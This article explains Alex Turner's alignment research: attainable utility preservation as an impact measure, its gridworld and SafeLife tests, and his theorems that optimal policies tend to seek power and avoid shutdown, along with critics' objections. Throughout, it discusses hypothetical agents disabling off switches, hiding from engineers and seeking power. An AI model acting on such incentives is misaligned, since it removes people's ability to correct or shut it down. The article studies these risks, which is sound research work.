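# Alex Turner on choosing impact measures and power-seeking as research problems

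## The 2021 interview and how Turner looked for problems

Alex Turner, who publishes as Alexander Matt Turner, researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. From 2018 to 2022, as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he worked mainly on two problems. One was how to keep an AI agent (a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal) from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. The other was whether capable agents would tend to seek power under most goals people might give them, and if so why. By late 2023 he had moved to Google DeepMind and was working on other questions.

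Turner discussed both problems on the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), where Daniel Filan interviews people who study how AI might cause a catastrophe. The episode, *Attainable Utility and Power with Alex Turner*, came out on 25 September 2021 and covers two papers. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Prasad Tadepalli, a co-author of both papers, supervised Turner's doctorate. Turner told Filan that he wrote the second paper because he could not explain why AUP worked. Near the end, Filan asked him how he gets research done.

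### A robot, a crate and a door

Both papers model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Conservative Agency* includes a test level in which a crate stands between the agent and its goal. A similar small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary: a robot has to cross a room to reach a door.

A state is a full description of the room at one moment, which here means the positions of the robot and the crate. An action is a step up, down, left or right, or staying put. The process is Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached its square. The reward function specifies the task by giving a number to each situation, here 1 for arriving at the door and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

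How much a late reward counts depends on the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. Turner and his co-authors used 0.996 by default, which makes for a farsighted agent. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot needs five steps if it shoves the crate aside into a corner, and seven if it walks around. A reward on the fifth step is worth 0.996 to the fourth power, about 0.984, and on the seventh step 0.996 to the sixth, about 0.976. These are the Q-values of setting off by the two routes. A Q-value measures how well an agent can do at a given goal if it takes a given action now and acts optimally afterwards. The two differ by less than one per cent, but an optimal policy goes by the larger number however small the gap, and so the robot shoves the crate. (With a discount rate of 0.5 the robot would be shortsighted, and the detour would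 be worth only a quarter as much as the direct route.)

The robot can push but cannot pull, so the crate stays in the corner permanently. This is a side effect, a change that the task did not require and that people may not want. Nothing in the reward function prevented this, because the reward does not depend on the crate. Q-values can also measure the damage. If a second goal is to get the crate under the window, the robot could have achieved it before the push, but afterwards every action has a Q-value of zero for that goal.

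Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as staying alive, serve most goals. A robot can't reach the door or move the crate to the window once someone has switched it off, so a robot with either goal has a reason to keep away from the off switch. Turner and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 version of the claim.

Alignment researchers also divide their problem into outer alignment, which means specifying the right objective for an AI, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained AI to pursue that objective. Leaving the crate out of the reward function is an outer alignment failure. Turner illustrated inner alignment on AXRP with an agent whose whole purpose is to see red forever. That objective is easy to specify with a webcam, but training might still produce a system that does something else. In 2021 he thought inner alignment was the more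 pressing problem. He still preferred to work on questions that bear on both, partly because such work would probably keep its value if researchers later decided they had divided the problem in the wrong place.

### Choosing a problem and attacking it

Turner described his working method in November 2019, two years before the interview, because someone asked him about it. In *How I do research*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, he admitted that mathematics still wasn't his comparative advantage after a year and a half of study. His method instead started with finding a problem. It should either seem plausibly important to AI safety, like low impact (AI that does its work without large side effects), or be a phenomenon that is "secretly confusing but not really explored", like instrumental convergence. He recommended corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch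 it off, to anyone looking for a problem.

The "or" means that someone following this advice may start on a phenomenon only because the usual explanation feels thin, before there is any case that a better one would help anybody. Turner told AXRP that he had more of this instinct than his colleagues at Oregon State. He would notice that a concept confused him, or that an important argument skipped some steps. Sometimes he found it unfortunate that an argument for AI risk held, and looked for a condition he could break.

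After picking a problem, Turner thought about it alone, using concrete cases, before he read anything. For side effects, he used the case of a robot that breaks a vase. The post calls the vase a red herring in hindsight, but says it helped him begin to understand the subject. To simplify the problem, he would next assume "a ridiculous amount of stuff, and then pare it down".

He gave his reasons for that step a few months later in *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020). He wrote that newcomers to alignment tend to demand a solution that handles both outer and inner alignment, performs as well as unsafe methods, trains about as fast, and comes with advance assurance that it will work. Nobody is going to think of a solution that meets all those demands at once. Turner's remedy is to drop constraints until the problem is still a little confusing but simple enough to make some progress on. His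 example was chess, for which Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had unlimited computing power. A practical program that could beat the best human players was still 47 years away, but the principle of searching through a tree of moves was no longer a mystery. The easier problem has to keep some of the original difficulty, or there is nothing to learn from it. The tactic also fails on questions that nobody has posed properly, such as free will, where it isn't clear what one would be relaxing. Turner thought he was usually too slow to start relaxing problems himself.

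By 2021 Turner was looking for what he called "the minimal working example of my confusion", the most trivial case in which some part of a problem still puzzled him. For instrumental convergence, that meant MDPs small enough to draw on a whiteboard. Each time he understood a piece, such as how an agent's incentives change with its discount rate, he went back to a list of open problems and checked whether any had become easier, though often none had. One of them was extending his results from special cases to general ones. He returned to it every three months or so for about a year and made no progress until roughly the third attempt. Keeping the list let him set the problem aside without abandoning it, and between attempts he worked on AUP, the more conventional part of his thesis.

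In the 2019 post, Turner insists that formal mathematics should come late. Formalising too early produces "useless mathy sludge", a precise statement of your own confusion. He expanded on this in *Math That Clicks* (2020), crediting Andrew Critch, a co-author of the power-seeking paper, with making explicit to him the central idea that a good definition should work in both directions. The concept leads you to the mathematics, and someone who sees only the mathematics, without its suggestive names, should be able to recognise the concept.

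In his worked example, defining information, listing the properties the quantity must have works better than guessing a definition. A first guess might be that you gain information about a hypothesis when its probability rises. That fits memorising a date in history or hearing a friend's address, but it fails for an astronomer who trusts Newton's mechanics and then observes that Mercury's orbit departs from the prediction. Newton's theory becomes less probable, so by this definition the astronomer has lost information, which is absurd. The list of properties starts with the requirement that an event that was certain to happen carries no information. The amount is never negative, and it grows as the event becomes less likely. For independent events, the amounts add up. Since the probabilities of independent events multiply, the quantity has to turn products into sums, and only the logarithm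 meets all these requirements: an event of probability *p* carries −log *p*. In base 2, a fair coin toss carries one bit and two tosses carry two. Anyone who dislikes the result now has to say which of the listed properties is wrong, which narrows the disagreement.

One of Turner's examples of a well-named concept was the contraction, which he described as bringing points closer together. A reader objected in the comments that the mathematical definition is stricter, because a contraction must multiply every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1. Turner agreed about the definition but replied that the mathematics still suggested the everyday idea, even if that idea was not enough to fully recover the definition.

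The last stage in the 2019 post is to attack the solution. Turner would break it, work out in depth why it broke, and repeat, without settling for patches. If a counterexample showed that the problem itself was badly posed, he restated the problem. He compared patching to passing test cases and thought it was the wrong aim. He wanted to reach the state of mind in which the right equation is obvious.

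### Thinking before reading

Turner's advice to think first and read later is the part of his method most open to doubt. When he worked on a problem, he ignored existing work as far as he could, because he didn't want to anchor on other people's framing and expected the work to be confused and unhelpful. He saw literature reviews as only proxy signals that someone had understood a subject. He told AXRP that the possibility of somebody already having a good formalisation of power "doesn't even enter my mind". His reason was that alignment had plenty of smart people but was a small field, so much remained for anyone to find. He thought in 2021 that this would stay true for at least several more years.

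Turner wrote in 2019 that the approach was reasonable for a field as young as alignment, but that he would not expect it to work in physics or abstract algebra. He also did not think it could replace basic skills, since it would be silly to work on logical uncertainty without knowing propositional logic. He spent much of 2018 and 2019 with textbooks on linear algebra, analysis, statistics and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward), but he skipped other people's answers to his own question.

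But he also extended the licence to any field that requires philosophy, where the work is to find the right formalism. His example for these fields is weak. He asked himself whether "responsibility for outcomes" has a simple core, concluded almost at once that it doesn't, without looking at the philosophical literature, and called this "the right move". He offered no check on the conclusion, and someone who had got it wrong in the same way would have felt just as sure.

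Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, discussed the limits of this advice a few weeks later in *Under what circumstances is “don’t look at existing research” good advice?* (2019). Sotala pointed out that in most fields, amateurs hold some intuitive assumption that is wrong for reasons they are unlikely to discover on their own. But a field's age doesn't determine whether the advice is good. Thinking afresh sometimes makes sense even in philosophy, which is old, and established sciences contain open questions on which the existing approaches may all be stuck at the same point. Several people who replied recommended an order of work instead of a rule about fields. They suggested thinking about the problem unaided, then reading everything others have done on it, then combining the two. The main argument against even the first step was that working from first principles takes far longer than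 reading.

Turner's papers allow a rough estimate of what he lost by thinking alone. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had proposed relative reachability, a measure that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Turner's solitary thinking led to a more general formula, which he and his colleagues showed contains relative reachability as a special case. They then analysed it using Krakovna's way of splitting such measures into separate design choices.

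The overlap with earlier work is closer for power. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they acknowledge that this matches a prominent view in philosophy, the "dispositional" one. They also cite empowerment, an existing measure of how far an agent's actions control what it will observe, and turnpike theory, in which economists study why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. Still, only the definition seems to have duplicated earlier work. Empowerment gives counterintuitive results in some cases where Turner's measure does not, and he and his co-authors present their theorems as the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do. A literature search in 2019 might have saved him some work on the definition, but it would not have given him the theorems.

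Turner's own experience is the best evidence against a strict reading of his advice. In *Problem relaxation as a tactic* he recalls a day in the spring of 2019 when he spent half an hour staring at a small diagram, trying to explain why most agents would go one way through it. Then he remembered a paper his adviser had made him read for his qualifying exam. It described reinforcement learning problems in terms of possible trajectories through the future, rather than the usual possible policies. His theory of power-seeking was built on that idea. The summer before, he had spent weeks on "lots and lots of reading" before he came up with AUP at a whiteboard. Both times he read first and thought alone afterwards, which is nearly the reverse of what he recommended.

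Turner's 2022 list of mistakes from his doctorate included deferring too much to other thinkers, but not reading too little. He has since noted on the 2019 post that, as of 2024, it no longer describes how he does research. He neither presents its examples as good practice nor necessarily renounces them, and he doesn't specify which of the habits he dropped.

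## 2018 to 2020: why Turner chose impact measures, and what he built

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent's action matters, so that designers can penalise large effects. Turner hoped that such a formula would be easier to find than a full description of what people want. Telling an AI exactly how to clean a room seemed very hard to him, but flagging actions that are obviously a big deal, such as wrecking the furniture, seemed easier. An AI with a roughly correct task and a penalty for such actions might then do useful work. On AXRP he described a practical version of this hope, about robots that can break things, and a more ambitious one, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The ambitious hope was that even if nobody could write down an objective with every nuance of human wishes, an AGI might still do something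 pretty good without changing the world too much.

### From molecules to AI safety

At the start of 2018, Turner was in the second year of his doctorate, doing research on molecules. In *Swimming Upstream*, a LessWrong post, he describes coming across a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, whose application required a research proposal. He had not read any AI safety results, so he opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and started working on the problem that interested him most. After about twenty minutes, he had the idea for his proposal. He suspected that somebody had already thought of it or it was obviously flawed, so he tried hard to break it and then ran experiments, which supported it.

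Changing supervisors was harder. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, heard about Turner's preparations for safety work and asked, "Why are you working on molecules, then?" His adviser disagreed with him about the importance of safety measures for more advanced AI and seemed unlikely to support a change of subject. If Turner left, he would lose his paid research position and have no promise of funding after the summer. He might have to take on serious debt or end his studies. He sought advice from safety researchers around the world and from his university's confidential services. He also imagined regretting the move a year later and worked out what would have gone wrong. He eventually switched to Tadepalli as his supervisor and spent the summer at CHAI under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who became a co-author of the AUP paper.

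Nearly all of this deliberation was about whether to work on AI safety at all. He chose side effects from someone else's list of problems because the topic appealed to him, and he does not mention comparing how much the problems mattered.

### Impact as a change in what an agent can do

Turner's proposal to CHAI, whitelisting, gave an agent a list of permitted changes to objects and penalised the rest. It treated impact as a change in the world, which led to a dilemma he recalls in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). If an agent is penalised for all effects on the world, whoever causes them, it has a reason to stop other people from causing any. If the measure exempts what other people do, the agent has a reason to get them to cause the effects it would be penalised for. Turner worried that finding this dilemma had put him out of a job.

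He got past this by dropping the idea of effects. In his 2019 post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he explains that he had been asking how different two states of the world are, when he should have asked why people find things impactful. Losing your keys or failing a critical exam changes what you can do next, even though it barely alters the physical world. A large physical change can also matter little to people. Turner imagined a choice between rotating a vast shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach and ruining the planet, apart from what you personally need to survive. Krakovna's relative reachability would rate the rotation as maximally impactful, because you could never get back to anything like the states you could have reached before. Most people would say that ruining the planet matters more.

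Turner therefore defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. An agent can reduce that ability by spending resources that other goals need, or increase it by gaining resources or power that make many goals easier. Making one paperclip barely changes it, while turning the planet into paperclips would ruin the chances of achieving almost every other goal.

A reader of the 2019 post objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to calculate its impact on people, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. Turner answered that his account only described why people find things impactful, and that he had not yet said what to build. AUP measures the agent's ability to achieve goals, not that of the people around it. Filan raised the matter again on AXRP, pointing out that a broken vase is a loss to its owner and not to the robot. Turner replied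 that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He added that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. This assumes that the robot's abilities track theirs, which he admitted is not always true.

### The formula

The 2018 version of AUP considered every computable goal and measured impact in units of what it takes to make one paperclip. Turner and colleagues reduced this in 2019 to something they could run. The designer supplies the task's reward function and a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent must have the option of doing nothing. For each action the agent then calculates:

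Penalty = the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Scale = the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of Q(doing nothing)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × Penalty / Scale

The penalty must be divided by Scale because the size of Q-values is arbitrary. Without this, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty even though the action's effects were the same. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much the penalty counts.

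In a simplified version of the robot and crate example, the robot makes a single choice and has two auxiliary goals. The Q-values for the two goals are 10 and 8 after waiting, 10 and 2 after pushing the crate into the corner, and 10 and 7 after walking round it. The Penalty is therefore 6 for pushing and 1 for walking round, and Scale is 18. The task reward is 1.0 for pushing and 0.9 for walking round. At λ = 1, pushing earns 1.0 − 6/18, about 0.67, and walking round earns 0.9 − 1/18, about 0.84, so the robot walks round. At λ = 0.1, the totals are about 0.97 and 0.89, so it pushes. The totals are equal at λ = 0.36, where the extra penalty for pushing, 5λ/18, cancels its 0.1 advantage in task reward.

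Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP with a method that adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds if a robot gets better at the right goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose that doing nothing leads to shutdown, after which the agent can achieve nothing. If it hides from its engineers instead, it keeps its abilities, which is a large gain compared with being shut down, so the formula penalises hiding.

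The comparison with doing nothing starts afresh at every step, which the paper calls the stepwise inaction baseline. If the agent compared the world with its starting state, it would be penalized for the movement of a clock's hands. If it compared the world with one in which it had never acted, it would have an incentive to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt would then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Filan's example was an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

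Looking only one step ahead misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. With a discount rate of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting has a Q-value of 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, although all 250 depends on whether the agent disables it. The full version of AUP uses a model of the environment to follow each option with several steps of doing nothing, then compares the Q-values at the end.

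### Tests in five small levels

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, small grids on which an episode lasts at most 20 steps. In Options, the agent should reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner. In Damage, it should not bump into a person pacing back and forth, and in Correction, it should not disable its off switch. Offset has the vase on the conveyor belt. In Interference, the agent should not stop a pallet that is on its way to a person. The reward functions had no terms for these side effects.

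The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. λ was 0.67. Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability, a standard agent without a penalty, and four variants of AUP that each changed one design choice.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
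| AUP looking one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard agent | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

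Only full AUP passed all five levels, but this is better evidence for the baseline and the two-sided penalty than for random goals. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five as well if it used the same baseline and two-sided penalty. They also designed the Correction level, which most of the rivals failed. The levels are also tiny, and in 2018 Turner had reported the objection that his earlier gridworld tests were like proving the intelligence of an ideal AI by showing that it can learn tic-tac-toe.

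More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, the agent should have needed an enormous number of random goals before one of them happened to protect the crate. This puzzle led to the power-seeking paper.

### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley had introduced this test suite in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disturb a fragile pattern just by coming near it. The side effect is damage to green cells. The agent's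 reward must ignore this damage, because if the reward penalised it, training the agent to avoid it would be trivial.

Random goals over billions of states would have taken far too long to learn, so the agent learned its auxiliary reward from random exploration. It explored for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it had seen into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning Q-values for that reward and 3.9 million on the task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The formula had also changed slightly, averaging the penalty over the auxiliary goals and no longer dividing by Scale.

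The main comparison was with PPO, a standard training algorithm, without any penalty. Three of the four tasks, the "append" tasks, reward the agent for maintaining grey cells in marked places, and the fourth, "prune", rewards it for removing red cells.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | higher | 28% |
| prune-still-easy | about the same | about 75% |
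| append-still (more green cells) | lower | 63% |
| append-spawn (new cells appear at random) | 111% | 39% |

A cruder method, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting state, did less damage than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still. But it consistently earned less reward, and usually none on append-spawn, the only task where the surroundings change by themselves. AUP let an agent move a crate and put it back with little penalty, which the cruder method did not. DQN, another standard algorithm without a penalty, eventually earned more than AUP on append-still-easy but did extremely badly on append-spawn. A fifth method replaced the learned auxiliary goal with a random function of the screen. It helped little on three tasks, but on append-spawn it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects.

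So one learned goal was enough. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse, the opposite of what had happened in the gridworlds, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did not know why. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs on append-still-easy with the same default settings, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, not 28%, and the results seemed to depend on which levels the program generated. Most of the tests also used the levels the agents had trained on. Even so, AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks without any information about green cells.

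### The door and the vase

A different problem concerned the stepwise baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. If it opens the door and then does nothing, the door stays open and the wind knocks over a vase, so the agent should close the door behind it.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door. The penalty for opening it already includes the predicted broken vase, whether or not the agent would have closed the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so walking away adds no further penalty. Turner pointed out to Filan that AUP even penalises the agent for closing the door, because saving the vase changes the agent's abilities compared with doing nothing.

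Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the beginning, where the vase is intact. But in the 2019 tests, that baseline was the one that made AUP put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Ideally, an agent would undo the harm from opening the door but keep the benefits of its task.

Filan suggested that the agent could treat the wind differently from people, or that it could undo the effects of intermediate steps, such as opening a door, and keep the effects of the goal itself. Turner thought either might work in practice, but that both would get messy and leave edge cases to exploit. He had liked the stepwise baseline because it makes people's responses to the agent part of the new default, but the formula doesn't distinguish those responses from a gust of wind. "I basically don't know yet", he said of a cleaner solution. He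 first wanted to understand what makes doing nothing a good standard of comparison, since in some environments an agent has no way to do nothing.

### Reasons for pessimism

Some researchers had doubted impact measures as a research direction since at least early 2019. That spring the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI among other things, gave Turner $30,000 for his thesis. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained the decision in its *April 2019* grant report. He admired that Turner had studied and reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, started on open problems long before finishing the recommended reading, and quickly produced something new. But Habryka thought that impact measures were "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and he asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement only of Turner's process.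 He would have recommended a smaller grant, or none, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work.

Habryka did not say why he was pessimistic about impact measures. On 10 April 2019, Turner publicly asked for the reasons and promised not to argue with them in his post. Several people who replied doubted that anyone could measure impact in the real world. Filan noted that any computer that does important work gives off heat, shifts the weather, and changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. A measure that ignores these effects needs a description of the world close to the one people use. Anyone who had such a description could perhaps teach the AI human values directly, without an impact measure, though Filan called this more an impression than a belief. Krakovna had similar worries and thought the most informative test would be to try impact measures on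 something bigger than gridworlds.

SafeLife was that kind of test, but it only partly answers them because, although chaotic, it is a game made of a few kinds of cell, with no air molecules to affect the penalty. Turner's answer on AXRP was to give the auxiliary goals the same format as the task's reward, so that they concern objects rather than molecules. He agreed with Filan that designers would then be supplying some information about what people care about, namely the level at which to describe the world, though in 2018 he had listed independence from human values among AUP's achievements.

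Other critics questioned how useful a working measure would be. Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the power-seeking paper, argued in March 2019 that it would be hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. He later added that a version of AUP strict enough to block catastrophic plans would also block most interesting ones. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected a different kind of disaster, in which AI makes the world change faster and faster until people can no longer understand or control it. He wasn't sure what "low impact" would mean for an AI meant to help people through that.

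This is the most damaging objection to Turner's choice, because better experiments would not remove it. But one later reviewer of *Towards a New Impact Measure* wrote that Turner had taken the approach far beyond what they had thought possible.

By September 2021, Turner was no longer very excited about the ambitious version of his hope. He asked Filan to imagine an AGI with a working knob for how much impact it may have. Competing firms would each want a little more impact than was safe, each would decide for itself, and somebody would turn the knob too far. Turner had raised a similar worry in 2019, when he asked for reasons for pessimism and spent five minutes listing his own. His list included the risk from the first person to set the limit too high or discard the measure, but he kept working on AUP.

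AUP also doesn't address inner alignment, since it only changes the objective that designers specify. Turner's last doubt was about maximising objectives at all, which an AUP agent still does, with a penalty subtracted from the objective. He had come to think that maximising almost any objective would lead an AI to choose a catastrophic outcome, and that people are not well described as maximising an objective either.

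## 2019 to 2021: why Turner turned to power-seeking, and what he proved

Turner could not explain why a few random auxiliary goals had been enough to protect the crate. He told AXRP that part of the answer was intuitive, since abilities tend to rise and fall together. A dead agent can't achieve either of two goals, and a faster one can probably achieve both more easily. But he had no formal account of why this happens or how strong the relationship would be in other environments.

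Working out what AUP would do in very small MDPs led Turner to instrumental convergence, because agents with most goals will avoid an action that ruins the chances of achieving most goals. For a while he suspected that convergence had no deep explanation and just followed from separate facts about the world. This didn't feel right to him, so he kept writing down examples.

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), the first version of the power-seeking paper, he argued against researchers who thought it anthropomorphic to expect machines to want power. He cited Steven Pinker's remark that "thinking does not imply subjugating" and concluded that, on a reasonable reading, his theorems contradicted such views. This was a bold conclusion, because the theorems covered only environments without randomness and assumed that the rewards of all states come independently from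 the same distribution. Real goals don't fit that assumption, since someone who wants a clean room cares about some states far more than others. It took him a year of repeated attempts to get beyond such neutral cases. The version that appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, uses an argument from symmetry that works for any reward function.

### Measuring power

In support of treating power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, Turner noted on AXRP that the French word *pouvoir* means both "power" and "to be able to". For a state s and a discount rate γ, the formal definition is:

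POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the expected value of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and the expected value is the average over all such draws. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would earn from s onwards by following an optimal policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to turn the total into a weighted average of the reward per future step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

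Suppose a robot can either let its engineers switch it off or walk into a hall that leads to three rooms. Once it enters a room, it can never leave. Every state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Once the robot is off, it stays off and gets the same reward at every step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has POWER 1/2. From the hall, the robot can pick the room with the highest reward. The chance that all three rewards are below x is x³, so the expected value of the highest is 3/4 (or n/(n + 1) for n rooms), and the hall has POWER 3/4.

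Options that are further away add less power. Turner compares a state that offers an immediate choice between two permanent end states with one that offers a choice of three after a one-step wait. With uniform rewards, the first has POWER 2/3 and the second has 1/2 + γ/4. The second state therefore has more POWER only if the discount rate γ is above 2/3.

### What "most reward functions" means

POWER measures what an agent could do rather than what it will do. Suppose the robot maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, so that only its end state matters. The four possible end states are the three rooms and being off. There are 24 ways to assign four distinct rewards to them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these. In the other 18, one of the rooms does, so it is optimal to walk into the hall.

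Symmetry gives the same answer without a list of all 24 assignments. If an assignment makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with the first room's makes the first room best. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so at least as many assignments favour the first room as favour shutdown. Swapping with the second and third rooms instead produces two more groups of six, and none of the groups overlap.

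Turner and colleagues turn this into a definition of "most". They start from a reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count the rearrangements under which each action is optimal. One action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if it is optimal under at least as many rearrangements, whatever reward function they started from. This definition allows ties, but the paper also proves when the other action fails to meet it.

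The vote can also start from a distribution over reward functions, which represents uncertainty about the agent's goal. If the distribution treats all states alike, rearranging the states changes nothing and there is only one voter, so the older, neutral case is a special case of the new result. Turner clarified the scope in a comment on *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, a fellow researcher's account of studying his work for a month. The results about optimal actions apply to every distribution over reward functions, while those about POWER require bounded rewards so that the average exists.

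Every rearrangement counts equally, though designers are far more likely to write some reward functions than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that designers may still find it hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In the robot's case it would be easy, because anyone who wants the robot to accept shutdown can pick one of the six assignments that favour shutdown. The count of 18 in 24 doesn't estimate how often designers would get this wrong.

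### The two main results

One result applies at every discount rate. Suppose the futures available after action A include a copy of all those available after action B, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the futures after B into futures available after A. Then, for most reward functions, A is at least as likely to be optimal as B, provided the agent can reach the states that follow A or B only by taking one of those actions now, or an equivalent one. A also leads to at least as much POWER for most reward functions, as long as the agent cannot return to its starting point after B.

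On AXRP, Turner gave the example of phoning a friend before going shopping. You can ask the friend to drive you around, or say that you hate them and never want to see them again. After the insult you can still do everything that doesn't involve the friend, so the futures still open to you are a copy of some of those you would have had otherwise. The copy has to be exact, which Turner called a delicate requirement.

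The other result is about agents that maximise average reward. Only the long-run outcome affects such an agent's average reward, such as a state it never leaves or a cycle of states it repeats forever. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. This result requires that the two sets share no states with the other outcomes that could be uniquely best for some goal. That condition is usually easier to satisfy, because the route to each outcome no longer matters.

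It follows that, for most reward functions, these agents do not end up in any particular permanent state if they have an alternative. A robot that could idle in the middle of a room may pass through that spot but tends not to stay there forever. It cannot leave a permanent shutdown, so it tends to avoid being shut down at all. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost gets one game-over screen, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though most are nothing like the game's score.

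The theorems also suggest an answer to the puzzle about AUP. Pushing the crate into a corner removes every future in which it is somewhere else, so even a few random goals are likely to include one that the agent can no longer achieve as well. This explains why AUP detects lost options, but not why those options should be ones that people care about.

### Where the results stop

Filan asked whether optimal policies always choose the actions that maximise power, and Turner said no. If you could teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, spending an extra step on an upgrade that added that spot would increase your power. But for most goals you would want to be somewhere else, so you would skip the upgrade and go there immediately.

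Turner and colleagues prove the same point with an environment in which one action leads to POWER 3/4 and another to 2/3, although the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Three rooms in a row give the same numbers. Suppose a very farsighted agent can enter at the first room or the second, and can then stay in any room forever or move east, but never west. Entering at the first room keeps all three available, but it is a detour unless the first room is the best one.

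Filan objected that the result in the Pac-Man example depends on what the game-over screen looks like. If it shows the final score, there are many possible endings, and most goals favour staying alive to reach them. If it shows only "game over", every game ends in the same state. An agent that maximises average reward then has no general preference for survival, because anything it does before the end is temporary. Turner accepted this and agreed that such agents were a bad model for that case. He suggested using agents with a discount rate slightly below 1, which still give weight to rewards along the way. He also suspected that a tiny change to the environment should only weaken the conclusions, but he had not proved it.

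In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the same dependence on counting in the opposite direction. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally, but if that is right, the number of states is also weak evidence about whether an agent would avoid ordinary shutdown. Both examples show that the theorems depend on which differences between states a goal is allowed to reward.

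Instrumental convergence disappears if goals can depend on the full history of actions and observations. Suppose a robot has two possible actions at each of three steps, and one of its first actions switches it off. In the formal model, it still chooses actions after shutdown, although they have no effect, so four histories begin with shutdown and four with staying on. Swapping the two groups shows that as many goals favour shutdown as favour staying on.

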